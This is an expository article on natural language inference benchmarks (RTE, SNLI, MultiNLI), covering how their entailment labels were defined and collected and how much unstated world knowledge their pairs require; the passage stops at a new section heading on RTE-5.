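# Natural language inference that depends on world knowledge, and what entailment benchmarks measure

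## The entailment task and how RTE, SNLI and MultiNLI were made

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one text follows from another. A person or program takes one text, the premise, as true and decides what it implies about another, the hypothesis. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have used the task to compare their systems since 2005. Two large datasets, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2017), later made it a standard test of how well a program understands sentences. The task's older name is recognising textual entailment (RTE). Poliak (2020) notes in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* that many papers treat the two names as synonyms.

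There are usually three labels. One SNLI premise that Poliak reprints is "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog", and it has a hypothesis for each label:

- Entailment: "A woman is on the phone." If the premise is true, so is this.
- Contradiction: "A woman is sleeping." The premise rules this out.
- Neutral: "A woman is walking her dog." She may have stopped in the middle of a walk, or the dog may belong to somebody else.

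The entailment holds in only one direction. The premise entails that a woman is on the phone, but we can't infer anything about a dog from that fact alone.

### What counts as following

In formal semantics, a text entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible circumstance in which the text is true. The European research network PASCAL ran the first RTE challenge, an open competition, in 2005. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) defines entailment more loosely for this challenge: a text T entails a hypothesis H if a person who reads T would typically conclude that H is "most likely true".

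One of their own pairs shows the difference. The text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. This does not strictly follow, because he could have died of his wounds in 1994, but the annotators marked the pair True. Under the guidelines, a very probable inference counted as entailment. The organisers set no numerical threshold for "very probable", and they told annotators to avoid vague pairs where the inference might be right but was not clearly very likely to be.

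The phrase "most likely true" was added to the definition of entailment shortly after the challenge began. In PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005), the definition requires only that people would typically infer the meaning of H from the meaning of T. The proceedings already included the rule about very probable inferences, so the later wording brought the definition into line with what annotators were doing. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* still used that wording.

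The definition also assumes that the typical reader has some background knowledge. Dagan and colleagues told annotators to take for granted that a company has a CEO, that a CEO is an employee and that an employee is a person, but not to presume highly specific facts such as the price Yahoo paid for Overture. Researchers have disagreed from the start about whether the task should involve background knowledge at all, as the next section discusses.

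### RTE: small sets made by experts

According to Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, expert annotators made the pairs for each of the first five RTE challenges. For the first round, the annotators worked mainly from news text and imitated the successes and failures of seven kinds of language software, including question answering, machine translation and information extraction (pulling specified types of fact out of text). The premise was typically a sentence from a news story, and the hypothesis was a shorter sentence.

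To make one question-answering pair, an annotator took the question "Who is Ariel Sharon?" and a snippet that a question-answering program had returned for it, "Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon, visited Prague". The annotator put the answer into the question to form the hypothesis "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister", which made a True pair. Software errors were a good source of False pairs. For example, one paraphrasing program had produced the rule that "X was found in Y" implies "Y contains X". Applied to a sentence about a girl found in Drummondville, the rule gives the hypothesis "Drummondville contains the girl".

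A second judge then labelled each pair without seeing the original context. The two judges agreed on roughly 80% of pairs. The organisers discarded the other 20%, and then a further 13% that looked controversial, which left 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing, half True and half False. Three participating teams later labelled some or all of the data themselves and matched the official answers 91% to 96% of the time. This high agreement is partly due to the filtering, which had already removed the pairs most likely to divide readers.

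Later RTE rounds used the same basic method with some changes. For the third, Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007) had three annotators judge each pair and again dropped the pairs on which the annotators disagreed, 19.2% of the total (*The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*). The first three rounds had only two labels in the main task. *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, describes how the fourth round split the negative label into contradiction and "unknown", RTE's word for neutral. One unknown pair has a text about a tornado that killed four people at an Iowa scout camp and the hypothesis that it killed four boy scouts. The dead could have been scouts, but the text does not identify them. Premises also got longer, from about 25 words on average in the first development set to as many as 100 in the fifth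 round.

None of these sets has more than 1,600 pairs, because the pairs took so much labour to make. Bentivogli and colleagues report that an expert created and labelled about six pairs an hour, and that nearly half of the pairs written for the fifth round failed the later checks. At six pairs an hour, a set the size of SNLI would take about 95,000 hours, not counting the checks.

### SNLI: captions and hypotheses written to order

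Neural networks need far more training examples than the RTE sets could supply. To provide them, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. It contains 570,152 pairs collected from about 2,500 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online.

Nearly all of SNLI's premises are photo captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 images. Other crowd workers had written these captions, which tend to describe a scene literally. The SNLI workers saw a caption but not the photo. The instructions told them to use "only the caption and what you know about the world" to write three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For the example caption "Two dogs are running through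 a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the possible one, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as the false one.

Workers were given a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it, rather than labeling existing pairs of sentences. This guarantees equal numbers of each label, but the workers' habits of phrasing can reveal the label, as discussed in the section on predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. The hypotheses average 8.3 words, compared with 14.1 for the premises.

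For about a tenth of the pairs, including all those in the development and test sets, four more workers each chose a label. Bowman and colleagues called a label "gold" if at least three of the five people, counting the writer, had chosen it. About 98% of the checked pairs got a gold label, and all five people agreed on 58%. Agreement was lowest on neutral pairs. Most of the training pairs have only the label their writer intended. Unlike the RTE organisers, Bowman and colleagues kept pairs on which one or two people dissented, so SNLI's test set contains many pairs on which readers differ.

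### The same-event assumption

The correct label for some sentence pairs depends on whether both sentences are assumed to describe the same event. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, give the example "The president visited Alabama" and "The president visited Mississippi". The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same visit, but neutral if they may describe different visits. Glockner and colleagues note that SNLI uses the first reading and the traditional RTE datasets use the second.

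Bowman and colleagues had worried about the same problem, using a pair of sentences about a boat sinking in the Pacific and a boat sinking in the Atlantic. They found it awkward either to assume that both sentences describe the same event or not to assume it. Without that assumption, almost the only sentences that contradict each other are broad claims. But assuming a single event makes "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because one event cannot be both.

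SNLI reduced doubt about whether two sentences referred to the same thing by requiring both to describe the same photograph. A worker who read that a dog was lying in the grass could safely assume it was the only dog in the picture, or at least the main one, and write a false caption about it. The SNLI paper acknowledges that this leaves some doubt, but it removes most of it, and the sandwich problem rarely arises when both sentences are captions for one scene.

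The drawback is that an SNLI label reflects a convention as well as the meaning of the two sentences. Someone who calls the president pair neutral is reasoning soundly under RTE's rules, but their answer would be marked wrong on SNLI.

### MultiNLI: the same method over ten genres

The photo captions used in SNLI cover a narrow range of English. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, found modal verbs such as "should" in under 1% of SNLI's development pairs and 28% of MultiNLI's. Verbs of belief, such as "know" and "think", occurred in under 1% of SNLI's pairs and 19% of MultiNLI's.

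The Multi-Genre NLI corpus, MultiNLI, has about 433,000 pairs with premises from ten sources. Nine come from the Open American National Corpus: face-to-face conversations, telephone calls, government documents, fundraising letters, the official report on the September 11 attacks, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, articles from the magazine *Slate*, travel guides, and short pieces on linguistics. The tenth is fiction. Five appear in the training data, so a system can be tested on both familiar genres (the "matched" set) and unfamiliar ones (the "mismatched" set).

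Williams and colleagues collected hypotheses much as Bowman and colleagues had. The 387 workers read lines of text and, for each line, wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about "the situation or event in the line", one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. The instructions had five versions, worded slightly differently for different genres. Workers were again allowed to use what they knew about the world. Four more people labelled each development and test pair.

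MultiNLI had no photograph to link the two sentences in a pair, and Williams and colleagues expected this to cause trouble with abstract material such as government prose. But agreement was almost the same as for SNLI, with all five labels matching on 58.2% of checked pairs, against 58.3%. They take this to mean that the workers shared one definition of the task, which seems right for most pairs, though some are still unclear. "I am a lacto-vegetarian" with the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" has the gold label neutral, but one checker chose entailment, understandably, since lacto-vegetarians eat dairy.

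### Accuracy, chance and the majority class

The main score on all three datasets is accuracy, the share of pairs for which a system gives the official label. Accuracy means little without a baseline for comparison. One baseline is the chance level, the average accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% with two labels and 33.3% with three. The other is the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

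| Dataset | Pairs | Labels | Chance level | Majority-class baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-1 | 1,367 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| RTE-3 | 1,600 | 2 | 50% | 51.25% (test set) |
| RTE-4 | 1,000 | 3 | 33.3% | 50% |
| RTE-5 | 1,200 | 3 | 33.3% | 50% |
| SNLI | 570,152 | 3 | 33.3% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | 432,702 | 3 | 33.3% | 36.5% matched, 35.6% mismatched |

The majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common label, can be far above chance. In RTE-4, half of the pairs were entailments, 35% were unknown and 15% were contradictions. The average three-way submission scored 50.65%, almost exactly what a program would get by answering "entailment" every time, though chance was 33.3%. Merging labels also changes the majority baseline, which rose to 66% when Bowman and colleagues combined SNLI's neutral and contradiction pairs into a single "not entailed" class.

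Scores on small test sets are noisier. On the 800 test pairs of the first RTE challenge, a system had to score above 53.5% to beat chance at the 5% significance level, and the entries scored between 50% and 60%. On SNLI's 10,000 test pairs, a system has to exceed chance by only about one percentage point to reach the same significance level.

How a system learned the task also matters. Fine-tuning means taking a model already trained on other data and training it further on labelled examples of the task. Few-shot prompting leaves the model unchanged and puts a handful of solved examples into its input before the new question. It is a common way to test large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text by predicting the next word.

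Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of the first kind with SICK, a smaller entailment dataset. Their neural network scored 46.7% on SICK after training on SNLI alone, 71.3% after training on SICK alone, and 80.8% after training on SNLI and then on SICK. The 46.7% score is low partly because the network labelled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. Bowman and colleagues suspect that the labelling instructions for the two datasets differed in subtle ways. If so, the extra training on SICK partly taught the network SICK's labelling conventions.

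### The claim that success shows understanding

The organisers of the first RTE challenge hoped it would be a common test of the inferences that many applications need, but warned that results on their data would not directly predict performance in any one application. Williams and colleagues made stronger claims about what scores on MultiNLI meant.

Williams and colleagues note in the MultiNLI paper that translation, question answering and dialogue all depend on understanding language, but each also poses some other hard problem, such as producing well-formed output or retrieving things from memory. A poor translation score could reflect either difficulty. NLI removes the second difficulty because the output is just one of three labels. Success, they write, requires a system to solve no difficult machine learning problem except representing the meanings of sentences well. To get the labels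 right, a model has to handle word meaning, quantifiers such as "all" and "some", tense, belief, modality, ambiguity, and which expressions refer to the same thing. A high score would then be evidence of general sentence understanding. Bowman and colleagues had similarly argued that nearly all questions about meaning in language come down to entailment and contradiction in context.

This is a persuasive account of what makes the task hard for a careful reader. But it supports a conclusion about test scores only if a program cannot find the right label some other way, and simple output does not guarantee that. If anything, with three possible answers and hundreds of thousands of training examples, a program has plenty of opportunity to learn which words tend to go with which label.

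Everything on the list of things a model must handle is a matter of language, but the workers who wrote the hypotheses were told to use their knowledge of the world. Williams and colleagues themselves observe that the hypotheses "can rely heavily on knowledge about the world". When they do, a model could represent both sentences perfectly and still lack the information needed to choose the right label.

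## How a conclusion can depend on knowledge the premise does not state

Most readers who learn that there are Algerians in Paris will conclude that there are Algerians in France. The premise does not mention France, so they must already know that Paris is in France. Korman, Mack and colleagues point out in *Defining Textual Entailment* that this inference fails by strict logical standards, because Paris could one day belong to another country.

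Let P be the premise, H the hypothesis, and K the background knowledge that a reader adds. The inference from P to H depends on knowledge if:

- P alone does not entail H;
- P and K together entail H;
- K alone does not entail H.

K should also be limited to things that readers already accept. Otherwise, we could choose K to be "if there are Algerians in Paris, then Austin is the capital of France". The premise and K would together entail that Austin is the capital of France, and the pair would meet all three conditions.

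But readers differ in what they know. A chemist sees that "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails "FeSO4·7H2O is green", but most people don't know that the name and the formula stand for the same compound. Korman and colleagues therefore define entailment relative to a group of readers. A text entails a hypothesis for a group if a typical member would be justified in inferring the hypothesis from the text. If the builders of a test don't specify a group, in practice the group is the people who labelled the data.

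### Why K alone must not be enough

The condition on K alone appears in the rules of the later RTE challenges, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran. In a 2009 pilot task, programs searched ten news articles on a topic for every sentence that entailed a given hypothesis, H. NIST's guidelines for the task, *Textual Entailment Search Pilot* (2009), require that "text and knowledge entail H, but knowledge alone cannot entail H". NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) repeats the rule.

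Without this rule, the premise stops mattering. Suppose H is "The ice is melting in the Antarctic" and K already includes that fact. Then K together with any premise entails H, even an unrelated premise such as a recipe. A search program could return every sentence in the collection and be right each time. On a test of labelled pairs, a program could get the right answer without reading the premise, as some language models do (see the section on recognising a familiar statement). Its score would measure its knowledge about ice rather than its ability to draw a conclusion from a text.

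Two of NIST's examples show how annotators applied the rule. "Global warming causes permafrost's shrinking" entails "Ice is melting in the Arctic", because the sentence reports that permafrost is shrinking and the reader knows that permafrost shrinks when the ice in it melts. But a speaker's remark that "this time, the problem is man-made" does not entail that ice is melting in the Antarctic. He means the melting ice, but a reader has to know about the melting already to understand him, and nothing else in the sentence supports the conclusion.

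This distinction can be very fine. One article contained the sentence "Rising air and ocean temperatures have been cited", and the context shows that someone cited them as a cause of shrinking Arctic ice. Under the guidelines, this sentence entails "High temperatures shrink the Arctic ice" but not "The ice is melting in the Arctic", because everything needed for the second hypothesis comes from the context. A reader could reasonably object that anyone who gives a cause for the melting also implies that the ice is melting.

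NIST's annotators also could not use what they had learned about the topic from other articles. For example, a sentence reporting that the trial of the novelist Orhan Pamuk "is expected to start on December 16" does not entail that he went to court that day, even though another article confirmed that he did. Trial dates often change, so a reader with only general knowledge could not be confident that he went.

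The standard RTE pairs do not always follow the rule. The fifth challenge includes the hypotheses that Cairo is in Egypt and that Emily Brontë wrote *Wuthering Heights*, and the third includes "Brazil is part of the United Nations". All three hypotheses are supported by their premises, but most people would give the same answers without reading the premises.

Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *A corpus of precise natural textual entailment problems*, discuss a harder case from the third challenge. The premise is that an atomic bomb exploded on Hiroshima in 1945, and the hypothesis is that one was dropped there. One of the experts they consulted rejected the entailment because bombs can explode without being dropped. Most readers know from history, not from the premise, that this bomb was dropped. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis remark that in such cases the premise at best jogs the reader's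 memory.

### Entailment as a rise in probability

Background knowledge often makes a conclusion likely without making it certain. If John was born in France, he probably speaks French, though he may have left as a baby. Glickman, Dagan and Koppel (2005), in *A Probabilistic Classification Approach for Lexical Textual Entailment*, proposed a definition that covers such cases. A text t entails a hypothesis h if

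Pr(h is true | t) > Pr(h is true).

The text entails the hypothesis if the hypothesis is more probable given the text than it was before anyone read the text. The probability of the hypothesis given the text also serves as a measure of confidence in the inference.

Equivalently, the pointwise mutual information of t and h, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, must be greater than 0. Glickman and colleagues print this threshold as 1, which is correct for the ratio but not for its logarithm. The companion paper, *A Probabilistic Setting and Lexical Cooccurrence Model for Textual Entailment* (Glickman and Dagan, 2005), correctly gives 0.

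There is no separate symbol for background knowledge in this definition, but we can add one:

Pr(H | P, K) > Pr(H | K).

In this form, the definition already rules out cases where K alone is enough, because if K makes H certain, the right-hand side is 1 and no premise can raise the probability of H above that. Glickman and Dagan likewise restrict entailment to hypotheses whose prior probability is below 1. They allow even "Paris is the capital of France" to have a prior below 1, because their probabilities describe what texts support and need not match the real world. A text can then entail a well-known fact, as long as the text gives some support for it.

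An example that Korman and colleagues use against the RTE definition shows that the inequality alone is far too weak. Its text is "John entered a million-ticket raffle". Before reading it, we would think it almost impossible that John had won this raffle, since we had no reason to think he had entered. Afterwards, if he has one ticket, his chance of winning is one in a million, which is higher, so by the inequality the text entails that John won. It also entails that he lost, because learning that he entered makes that more likely too.

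Glickman and Dagan add that practical applications would normally require the probability of the hypothesis given the text to be high. This requirement rules out the conclusion that John won the raffle, but not the conclusion that he lost, which is 99.9999% likely. Korman and colleagues think the text does not entail that he lost, because it leaves open who won. Their own definition therefore does not mention probability. It requires that a reader be justified in inferring that the hypothesis is true, not just that it is very likely. This excludes the conclusion that John lost, but annotators have to decide how much evidence justifies an inference.

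The probabilities also depend on why people write things down. Glickman and Dagan expect that "His father was born in Italy" would not entail "He was born in Italy", even though most people whose fathers were born in Italy were probably born there too. Their reason is that people tend to mention a father's birthplace when it differs from the child's. K therefore includes this fact about what writers mention, as well as facts about families.

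To use the definition, a program needs a way to estimate the probabilities. Glickman and Dagan estimated them from word counts. For each word u in the hypothesis and each word v in the text, they calculated the share of documents containing v that also contain u. They then took the highest share for each hypothesis word and multiplied these together. This method scored 59% on the first RTE test set, near the top of the entries. The program used only data on which words tend to occur in the same documents, with no facts or rules.

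### Word meaning, facts, expectations and theories

Glickman and Dagan wanted to cover inferences that depend on knowledge of language, such as from murdering to killing, and inferences that depend on knowledge of the world, such as from living in Paris to living in France. They did not separate the two kinds of knowledge, and they thought it unclear where to draw a line between them. When testing a program's knowledge, though, it helps to distinguish four kinds, because a program could acquire them in different ways.

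The simplest kind of unstated knowledge is word meaning. In an example from *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?* (Clark, 2018; written in 2010), the premise mentions that Ian Tomlinson worked as a newsagent, and the hypothesis is that he was a newspaper vendor. To make this inference, a reader needs little more than a dictionary definition of "newsagent".

A single fact, such as Tauranga being in New Zealand, supports only a narrow set of inferences. A program could look up such facts one at a time.

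Some inferences depend on everyday expectations about how things usually go. In one RTE-3 pair, Carl Smith is in a coma, and on August 8 his parents consent to doctors turning off his life support machine. The hypothesis is that he died on August 8. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis list two missing premises: that turning off life support always results in the patient's death, and that the doctors turned it off on the day the parents consented. Neither is true in every case, but both are reasonable guesses.

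A domain theory is a connected set of general principles about a field, from which a reader can draw many conclusions. Clark's analysis of a text about a murder trial shows how knowledge of court procedure can serve as a domain theory. The text begins with an unnamed Spanish man who has admitted killing a Welsh couple. It then reports that Juan Carmelo Santana told the jury he blamed "the drink and drugs he had taken" for the attacks. The hypothesis is that Santana killed the couple.

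The text never states that Santana is the Spanish man. To infer this, a reader has to know that juries sit at trials and that people such as the judge, lawyers, witnesses and defendant might speak to them. Santana blames drugs that he himself took, and defendants often make such excuses, so he is probably the defendant. Clark notes that if Santana had blamed drugs "the murderer had taken", he would more likely be the defence lawyer. Unlike a list of facts about past trials, this knowledge of how trials work gives a different answer when the wording changes, and it would apply equally well to a trial nobody has written about.

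These categories overlap. One RTE-5 premise mentions a flood on the Red River, and the hypothesis is that the river will overflow its banks. Clark could not get the whole inference from WordNet, a large database of English word definitions. WordNet describes a flood as water overflowing onto normally dry land, and a bank as sloping land beside water. Neither definition includes the fact that the bank lies between the river and the dry land. That fact could count as word meaning or as knowledge about rivers, depending on how much we expect a dictionary to contain.

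### A reaction that gives off heat

Consider this pair from the diagnostic set of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests:

- P: "The reaction was strongly exothermic."
- H: "The reaction media got very hot."

The reaction media are the liquids or other materials in which the reaction takes place. The premise does not mention temperature, so a reader needs to know at least three more things to reach the hypothesis.

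By definition, an exothermic reaction releases heat, and a strongly exothermic one releases a lot of it. This does not yet entail H, because releasing heat, which is energy, is not the same as raising the temperature of a particular material.

The link between the two is a physical principle. If a material takes in more heat than it loses, and it is not melting or boiling, its temperature rises. The size of the rise is

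ΔT = (Q − Q_out) / (m × c),

where Q is the heat released into the material, Q_out is the heat that leaves it, m is its mass, and c is its specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree.

Even with the principle, the conclusion depends on the value of Q_out, which P does not state. Unless told otherwise, readers assume that nothing carried most of the heat away. They also assume that the mixture did not start out extremely cold and that there was not a huge amount of it.

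A numerical example shows the role of the default. Suppose the reaction releases 250 kilojoules into one kilogram of water at 20°C. Water's specific heat is about 4.18 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, so if no heat escapes, the temperature rises by about 60 degrees, to 80°C, which most people would call very hot. If a cooling system removes 240 of the 250 kilojoules, the temperature rises by only about 2.4 degrees.

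If the premise instead reads "The reaction was strongly exothermic and took place in a well-cooled reactor", H no longer follows. The definition of "exothermic" and the physics are the same, but readers can no longer assume that the heat stayed in the mixture. The right label is neutral, not contradiction, because even a good cooling system might not have removed heat as fast as the reaction released it.

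In classical logic, if some premises entail a conclusion, they still entail it after we add more premises. Inferences that rest on defaults are non-monotonic, which means that new information can defeat them. Korman and colleagues argue that textual entailment is non-monotonic too, but their examples depend on tone. "Bill is so responsible" entails that Bill is responsible, until we learn that the previous sentence was about Bill forgetting his alarm again, which makes the remark sarcastic. The extra text changes what we take the writer to mean, whereas in the reactor example the sentence keeps its meaning and the default just no longer applies.

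The pair also meets the condition on K alone, because someone could know all of thermodynamics without knowing whether this particular mixture got hot.

But a program can get the original pair right without using the physics, because "exothermic" and "hot" often occur in the same documents. Glickman and Dagan's word-counting method would be an extreme case. It scores each hypothesis word by its best match anywhere in the text, so adding words such as "in a well-cooled reactor" to the text can never lower the score for the hypothesis that the mixture got very hot.

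### Three bombings in Iraq

The exothermic example needs one piece of theory and a default. Many RTE pairs instead need several small pieces of knowledge that are easy for a person. In one RTE-5 pair from Clark's note, the hypothesis is that three major bombings in Iraq killed over 40 people within a week. The official label is entailment.

According to the premise, three major bombings in less than a week will worry leaders in Baghdad and Washington. A car bomb killed 10 people at a cattle market in Babel province, south of Baghdad, a suicide attack on a police academy "in the capital" killed more than 30, and a bombing in Abu Ghraib killed and wounded many people. The premise does not mention Iraq or give a total number of deaths.

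To reach the hypothesis, a reader has to do the following:

- Coreference: recognise that the three attacks described are the "three major bombings" of the opening sentence, and not three further ones.
- Ellipsis: understand "more than 30 died" as more than 30 people.
- Addition: add 10 to more than 30 to get more than 40. The deaths at Abu Ghraib only increase the total.
- Geography: place all three attacks in Iraq.

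Clark thought the geography was the hardest part, because the text only hints at the country. The reader needs to know that Babel is an Iraqi province, or to expect that when a journalist locates a place by a nearby city, both are in the same country. Knowing that Baghdad is in Iraq is not enough, since parts of Saudi Arabia are also south of Baghdad. "The capital" is ambiguous too, because the premise has just named two capitals, Baghdad and Washington. Readers choose Baghdad easily because the rest of the story is about the area around it.

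Here, too, K alone is not enough. A map of Iraq and the rules of arithmetic reveal nothing about what happened that week.

Clark analysed about 20 RTE-5 pairs in this way. He mostly chose pairs that needed world knowledge and that his own program, BLUE, had got wrong; it answered only four of them correctly. We therefore can't use his sample to estimate how often RTE-5 as a whole requires such knowledge, but it does show what kinds of knowledge hard pairs involve. His index has 20 themes, including arithmetic, geography, coreference, metonymy (using one thing's name for a related thing, as in "China" for the Chinese government) and "scripts", which are familiar sequences of events. In one pair that needs a script, a politician drops out of a leadership race to back his rival, and the hypothesis is that he supports the rival. It helps to know that politicians who leave a race often back a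 rival.

Most of the difficult pairs need several of these at once, which makes failures hard to diagnose. If a program gets the Iraq pair wrong, it might lack information about where Abu Ghraib is, or it might have failed to connect the opening sentence to the rest.

Clark also checked whether existing resources contained the missing rules. DIRT, a database of paraphrases collected automatically from text, had the rules that anyone who backs a person is a supporter of that person and that the winner of something is its recipient. Clark found this impressive, though he noted that people can win an election without receiving anything. But he could not find a complete rule for rivers and their banks.

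Clark doubted some of the official labels, including those of two pairs labeled entailment. In one, the premise describes India's child malnourishment levels as "on a par with" those of Eritrea and Burkina Faso, and the hypothesis is that all three have the same rate. Clark observed that this does not strictly follow, because "on a par with" means similar. In the other, US officials say that a North Korean satellite launch is a disguised missile test, and the hypothesis is that the US "fears" this. Clark called the step from saying to fearing largely unwarranted, although he could construct a plausible argument for it because the US was trying to stop the launch. The annotators had accepted the unstated knowledge K without writing it down, and when Clark wrote it down, parts of it looked doubtful.

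### The dispute over the definition

Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected to this mixture in a 2005 paper, soon after the first RTE challenge. They argued for separating inferences that need only the language of a text from those that also need world knowledge. In a passage Poliak quotes, they wrote that language programs "cannot be held responsible for knowledge of what goes on in the world". They added that a program has no claim to understand language if it can't cope with textual inferences.

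According to Poliak, some researchers preferred the name "textual inference" because RTE pairs involve more than entailment. Some pairs depend on world knowledge and others on implicature, which is what a writer suggests without stating it. For example, "Most of the passengers survived" suggests that some died, but the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived.

Christopher Manning replied in 2006, largely for practical reasons, that the task should rely on the judgement of ordinary readers with no training in semantics. Someone using a search engine wants the documents that support a claim, whatever kind of knowledge connects the two. The abstract of his talk that year for Stanford's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision* describes the goal as drawing conclusions from a text as a human would, with "any necessary common sense knowledge".

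The example in the abstract is a report that Romano Prodi met George Bush to discuss abolishing farming subsidies in Europe and the US. A reader should conclude that Bush has met Prodi and that there are farming subsidies in the US. Ordinary readers accept both conclusions without noticing a difference, but a semanticist would treat them differently, because the report asserts that the meeting happened and only assumes that the subsidies exist.

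Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen replied in *Circumscribing Is Not Excluding* that Manning had misread them. They wanted to mark the boundaries between kinds of inference, which can be done without excluding the pairs that need world knowledge.

These positions lead to different tests. If we want to test language alone, as a strict reading of the 2005 paper suggests, experts have to remove every pair that needs outside facts or else write those facts into the premise. A wrong answer would then point to a problem with language. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis tried something close to this with 150 RTE-3 pairs whose official label was entailment. Experts in logic or linguistics judged each pair again, three to a pair, and could write down any missing premises. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis then combined the answers into a final judgement:

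| Final judgement | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Entailment as it stands | 44 |
| Entailment once missing premises are added | 64 |
| Not entailment | 42 |

So fewer than a third of these official entailments held without added premises, and missing world knowledge was only part of the reason. In 12 of the 42 rejected pairs, the RTE annotators had treated someone's claim as fact, such as a British Medical Association warning that mental health problems among the young were increasing. Of the missing premises that Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis classified, 15 concerned word meaning, 13 world knowledge and 9 other subtleties of language.

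The work was also slow, taking nearly six months for 150 pairs, and the experts often disagreed. All three agreed on whether the entailment was open to doubt for only 48% of the pairs. Sometimes they agreed on what knowledge the premise left out but not on the label. For example, one premise describes Philip Morris as the company that makes Marlboro cigarettes, and the hypothesis is that it owns the brand. Two experts answered yes, provided that making a product involves owning its brand, while the third answered no because a company can make a product without owning its brand.

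A test based on Manning's approach takes much less work to build. The builder asks ordinary readers for their judgements and keeps the pairs on which enough of them agree. SNLI and MultiNLI were checked in much the same way. The labels reflect conclusions people actually draw, which is what a search engine needs. But nobody records K, so we cannot tell from a wrong answer whether the program lacked a fact or misunderstood a sentence. The labels can also depend on who the readers are, as with ferrous sulfate.

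The 2006 reply suggests keeping the knowledge-dependent pairs and labelling what each one depends on. This takes more work than collecting ordinary readers' judgements, and people would still argue about boundary cases such as the river and its banks, but the extra work seems worthwhile for measuring knowledge-based inference. If each pair includes its K, a tester can check whether K alone gives the answer, and can add K to the premise to see whether a program that failed was only missing that information.

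## How much world knowledge the standard datasets demand

RTE, SNLI and MultiNLI do not include labels for the background knowledge each pair needs. Researchers have since examined samples of RTE and MultiNLI by hand. Their estimates of how many pairs need such knowledge range from 6% to the vast majority, mainly because they counted different things.

### RTE: from syntax to world knowledge

Lucy Vanderwende, Deborah Coughlin and Bill Dolan of Microsoft Research made an early estimate in a 2005 paper in PASCAL's workshop proceedings. They asked how many of the 800 test pairs in the first RTE challenge could be settled by a perfect parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of every sentence correctly. Real parsers make mistakes, so two linguists judged the pairs by hand. For each pair, they decided whether syntax alone showed the hypothesis to be true, showed it to be false,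 or was not enough. They also noted whether a general-purpose thesaurus would help.

Syntax is enough to judge entailment, for example, in a text where Latvia "defeated World Cup semifinalist Turkey". A parser that identifies the winner and the loser can accept "Turkey is defeated by Latvia" and reject "Latvia is defeated by Turkey".

The linguists found that 37% of the pairs could be decided by syntax alone, and 49% by syntax plus a thesaurus. Vanderwende and Dolan (2006), in *What Syntax Can Contribute in the Entailment Task*, revised these figures to 34% and 48%. So about half the pairs needed more than syntax and a thesaurus, though not always world knowledge. For example, one pair requires only recognizing as a paraphrase that countries "participated in" a summit if it "brought together" their leaders.

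The finding that syntax and a thesaurus can settle half the pairs is less secure than it looks. Within that half, the linguists in the 2005 count called 244 pairs false and only 147 true, although the full test set had 400 of each. They often called a hypothesis false because nothing in the text had a matching structure. For example, they rejected "A baby girl bought an ambulance at a Melbourne shopping mall" because nobody in the text buys anything. This is a sensible guess, but the same rule would reject the exothermic reaction pair, whose premise does not mention temperature. The linguists disagreed on 28% of all pairs, mostly over whether to answer "false" or "not enough".

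Vanderwende, Menezes and Snow (2016; written in 2006) point out in *Microsoft Research at RTE-2* that a program that judged 48% of the pairs correctly and guessed the rest would score 74%. The program they built on this plan scored 60.25% on the second challenge, so programs at that time could still improve a lot by handling syntax and synonyms better before they needed any facts about the world.

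Clark, Murray and colleagues (2007), in *On the Role of Lexical and World Knowledge in RTE3*, came to a very different conclusion about the third challenge. They examined 100 pairs labelled as entailments, a quarter of those in the test set. Very few depended only on syntax and simple word relations such as synonymy, and the vast majority needed significant world knowledge. The largest category was small facts about what usually happens, for example that a bear that kills someone attacks them first. Other pairs needed knowledge of familiar sequences of events. One described Kiesbauer as the "target of a letter bomb", and concluding that somebody sent Kiesbauer the bomb requires knowing that letter bombs are sent to their targets.

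The estimates differ partly because Clark and colleagues looked only at entailments, which the Microsoft linguists had also found harder to settle. Clark and colleagues also asked what a program would need to justify the label, whereas Vanderwende and her colleagues asked when syntax is enough to predict it. A program could easily get the letter bomb pair right without any knowledge of how bombs reach people, because both sentences contain "letter bomb" and "Kiesbauer". The higher estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge a program needs for a good score.

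### RTE-5: 108 pairs and 221 pieces of knowledge

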